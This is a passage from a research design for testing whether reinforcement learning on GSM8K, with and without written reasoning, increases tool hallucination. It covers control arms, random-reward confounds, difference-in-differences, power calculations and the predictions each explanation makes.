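| Reasoning | GSM8K with written working and a reward for correct answers | The reference for the other arms |
| Direct answers | Same, but the model writes only the final answer | Whether written reasoning contributes |
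| Random rewards | Same as the reasoning arm, with rewards unrelated to correctness | Whether rewarding correct answers contributes |
| Rewarded declining | Same as the reasoning arm, but 10% of problems are unanswerable and only declining them earns the reward | Whether practice at declining prevents the effect |
| Few problems | Same as the reasoning arm, but with 100 problems repeated throughout | Whether repetition contributes |

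All prompts should give the model the option to say "I don't know". If only the declining arm had that option, it would differ from the reasoning arm in two ways. Yin and colleagues' mathematics prompt may not have offered it, so a few extra runs should use their original recipe to check that the result replicates.

In RL the model writes a new answer each time it sees a problem, so the few-problems arm tests the effect of repeating problems but not of repeating texts. Testing repeated texts would require a separate pair of SFT runs modelled on Sheikh's.

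Each checkpoint should answer the no-tool and distractor requests, and the same requests with the right tool available. Without that comparison, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The evaluation also needs unanswerable questions that don't involve tools, an instruction-following test and a few unrelated tasks. The judge shouldn't know which arm a response came from, and should count invented tools, invented facts and misuse of the distractor separately. The distractor requests should run both with and without the instruction to box the answer, because that instruction may act as a cue.

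### Random rewards as a control

Random rewards are not a reliable placebo for RL, because they can have a large effect even though they carry no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each answer a reward of 1 with a probability of 50%, whatever it said. After 300 steps, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing or got worse.

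Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can change a token's probability in one update. For a token with a probability of 0.9, a typical limit of 20% allows a range from 0.72 to 1.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, only the lower limit has any effect. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel on average, but clipping slightly favours likely tokens, which can strengthen the model's existing behaviours.

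*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two competing explanations for the gains from random rewards, and the dispute remains open. One is that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and on a test the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards lead the model to recall stored answers. The other explanation is that the effect depends on the model's strength, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve and the clipping bias seems too small to carry a useful signal.

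Shao and colleagues found that with random and other uninformative rewards, the share of answers in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code it couldn't run rose from 65% to over 90%. In a tool test, writing such code and presenting its result looks much like inventing a tool. If invented tools became more common in the random-reward arm, researchers would therefore need to check how many of the responses contained code. They should also repeat the main arms with a model from another family that has room to get worse.

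The random-reward arm should use exactly the same prompts as the reasoning arm, because the wording of the prompt also affects the results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train an OLMo 2 model on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the strings. Even without a problem to solve, the prompt could bring out useful behaviour that some of the random updates then reinforced.

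Another drawback of coin-flip rewards here is that the random arm would get more updates. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be correct about 43% of the time, and rewards based on correctness then produce no update. With coin flips, all eight rewards match less than 1% of the time. A better control is to score the answers as usual and then shuffle the rewards within each group. Each group keeps the same average and spread, but the rewards no longer depend on which answers were correct.

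### Equal steps and equal gains

Comparing the arms after the same number of steps shows the overall effect of each kind of training. But the reasoning arm may invent more tools simply because it learned more, as could have happened in Yin and colleagues' tool experiment. To check for this, researchers would save frequent checkpoints of the reasoning arm and compare the final direct-answer model with the reasoning checkpoint that had improved equally at mathematics.

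The reasoning and direct-answer models also start from different rates of invented tools, because the tests ask one to reason and the other to answer directly. A difference-in-differences removes that initial gap by comparing the changes:

$$\text{DiD} = (h_{R,\text{after}} - h_{R,\text{before}}) - (h_{D,\text{after}} - h_{D,\text{before}})$$

$h$ is the hallucination rate, $R$ is the reasoning arm and $D$ is the direct-answer arm. Sheikh's extra loss is the same calculation applied to accuracy. If both arms start from the same model with the same prompts, the starting rates cancel and only the final rates matter.

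The rates in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Comparison | Reasoning arm (%) | Direct-answer arm (%) | Difference-in-differences (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 36 → 61 | 33 → 42 | 25 − 9 = 16 |
| Equal mathematics gain | 36 → 45 | 33 → 42 | 9 − 9 = 0 |

With these results, written reasoning would increase invented tools only by helping the model learn more. If the difference stayed near 16 points at equal gain, the reasoning would seem to have an effect of its own.

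Equal gain is hard to define, though. A rise in accuracy from 85% to 92% with reasoning removes almost half of the errors, while a rise from 25% to 35% without it is larger in points but removes only about an eighth. Researchers should choose a measure in advance and check whether another gives the same answer. Matching on gain can also introduce new differences, because the slower arm will have made more updates and may have drifted further from the original model. A random-reward arm that doesn't improve at mathematics can't be matched this way. For these reasons, the experiment needs both comparisons.

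The calculation also assumes that, without the difference in reasoning, the two rates would have changed by the same number of percentage points. This is unlikely if one of them is close to 0% or 100%.

### How many requests and training runs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 40% at the 5% significance level. If the two arms answer separate sets of requests, each needs

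$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With $p_1 = 0.35$ and $p_2 = 0.40$, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 requests per arm. With the 296 requests in SimpleToolHalluBench, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 11 percentage points. The large rises Yin and colleagues saw were big enough to detect this reliably, but most of the differences between models with and without thinking were not.

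Giving both arms the same requests can considerably reduce the number needed. The reduction depends on how often the two arms get different verdicts on the same request. If they differ on 20% of requests, about 620 requests are enough to detect the same 5-point rise. If verdicts in the two arms are unrelated, they differ on 47% of requests, and pairing doesn't reduce the number needed.

Other requirements increase the number of requests needed. Comparing four arms with the reasoning arm gives four chances of a false alarm, and dividing the 5% significance level by four to allow for this raises the unpaired figure from 1,470 to about 2,090. A difference-in-differences combines four measured rates instead of two, so it needs roughly twice as many requests to detect a difference of the same size. The 95% interval for the invented 16-point result would be about 11 to 21 points with 1,470 separate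 requests for each rate, and about 5 to 27 points with 296.

Writing five requests for each of the 296 tools would produce 1,480 requests, but they wouldn't be independent, because a model that invents a clock for one request will probably do so for the next one about the same tool. If results for the same tool have a correlation of 0.3 (also an invented number), the 1,480 requests carry about as much information as 670 independent ones. Adding new tools would therefore help more than adding requests about the old ones.

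Sending more requests doesn't reduce the variation between training runs either. If the final rates of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, five runs per arm give about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two arms. An experiment with five arms would then need 25 runs. The 5-point figure is a guess, so a few pilot runs should come first. If training varies as much as it did in Sheikh's experiment, even 25 runs would detect only large effects.

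### What the results would mean

The researchers should write down what each explanation predicts before they run the experiment.

| Explanation | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Accuracy lags on new mathematics problems, and invented tools rise mainly in the few-problems arm | An equal rise in the reasoning arm, with no gap on new problems |
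| Over-specialisation | Losses on other tasks, largest where the mathematics format doesn't fit | Stable results on other tasks |
| Overtraining | Invented tools rise only after mathematics accuracy levels off | A clear rise while accuracy is still improving |
| Forgetting | Many old skills decline, including the use of available tools, and abstention recovers slowly | Other skills hold, and a little unrelated training restores abstention |
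| Transfer of a habit of always answering | Similar rises with and without reasoning at equal gain, more answers to other unanswerable questions, and little rise in the declining arm | An equal rise in the declining arm, although the model has learned to decline unanswerable mathematics problems |
| Transfer of a habit of filling gaps while reasoning | A larger rise with reasoning than without it, at equal steps and at equal gain | No difference between those two arms |
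| A general side effect of RL | A similar rise with random and correct rewards | Little or no rise with random rewards |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, reasoning might strengthen a habit of always answering. Models would then invent tools more often in both the reasoning and direct-answer arms, with a larger increase in the reasoning arm.

Teaching a model to decline might reduce invented tools regardless of what had made them more common, so a reduction in the declining arm wouldn't by itself identify the cause. The result would be more informative if the model also kept using the tools it did have.

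A rise with random rewards could have at least two explanations. The training might have damaged the model's ability to detect a missing tool, or it might have strengthened an existing tendency to invent tools. Recovery training and tests of other old skills would help distinguish these explanations.

If invented tools didn't become more common in either the reasoning arm or the runs that used the original recipe, Yin and colleagues' result would most likely have come from an unusual training run or some detail of their set-up. If they became more common only with the original recipe, the option to say "I don't know" would be the first thing to investigate, because it would be the main difference between that recipe and the reasoning arm.
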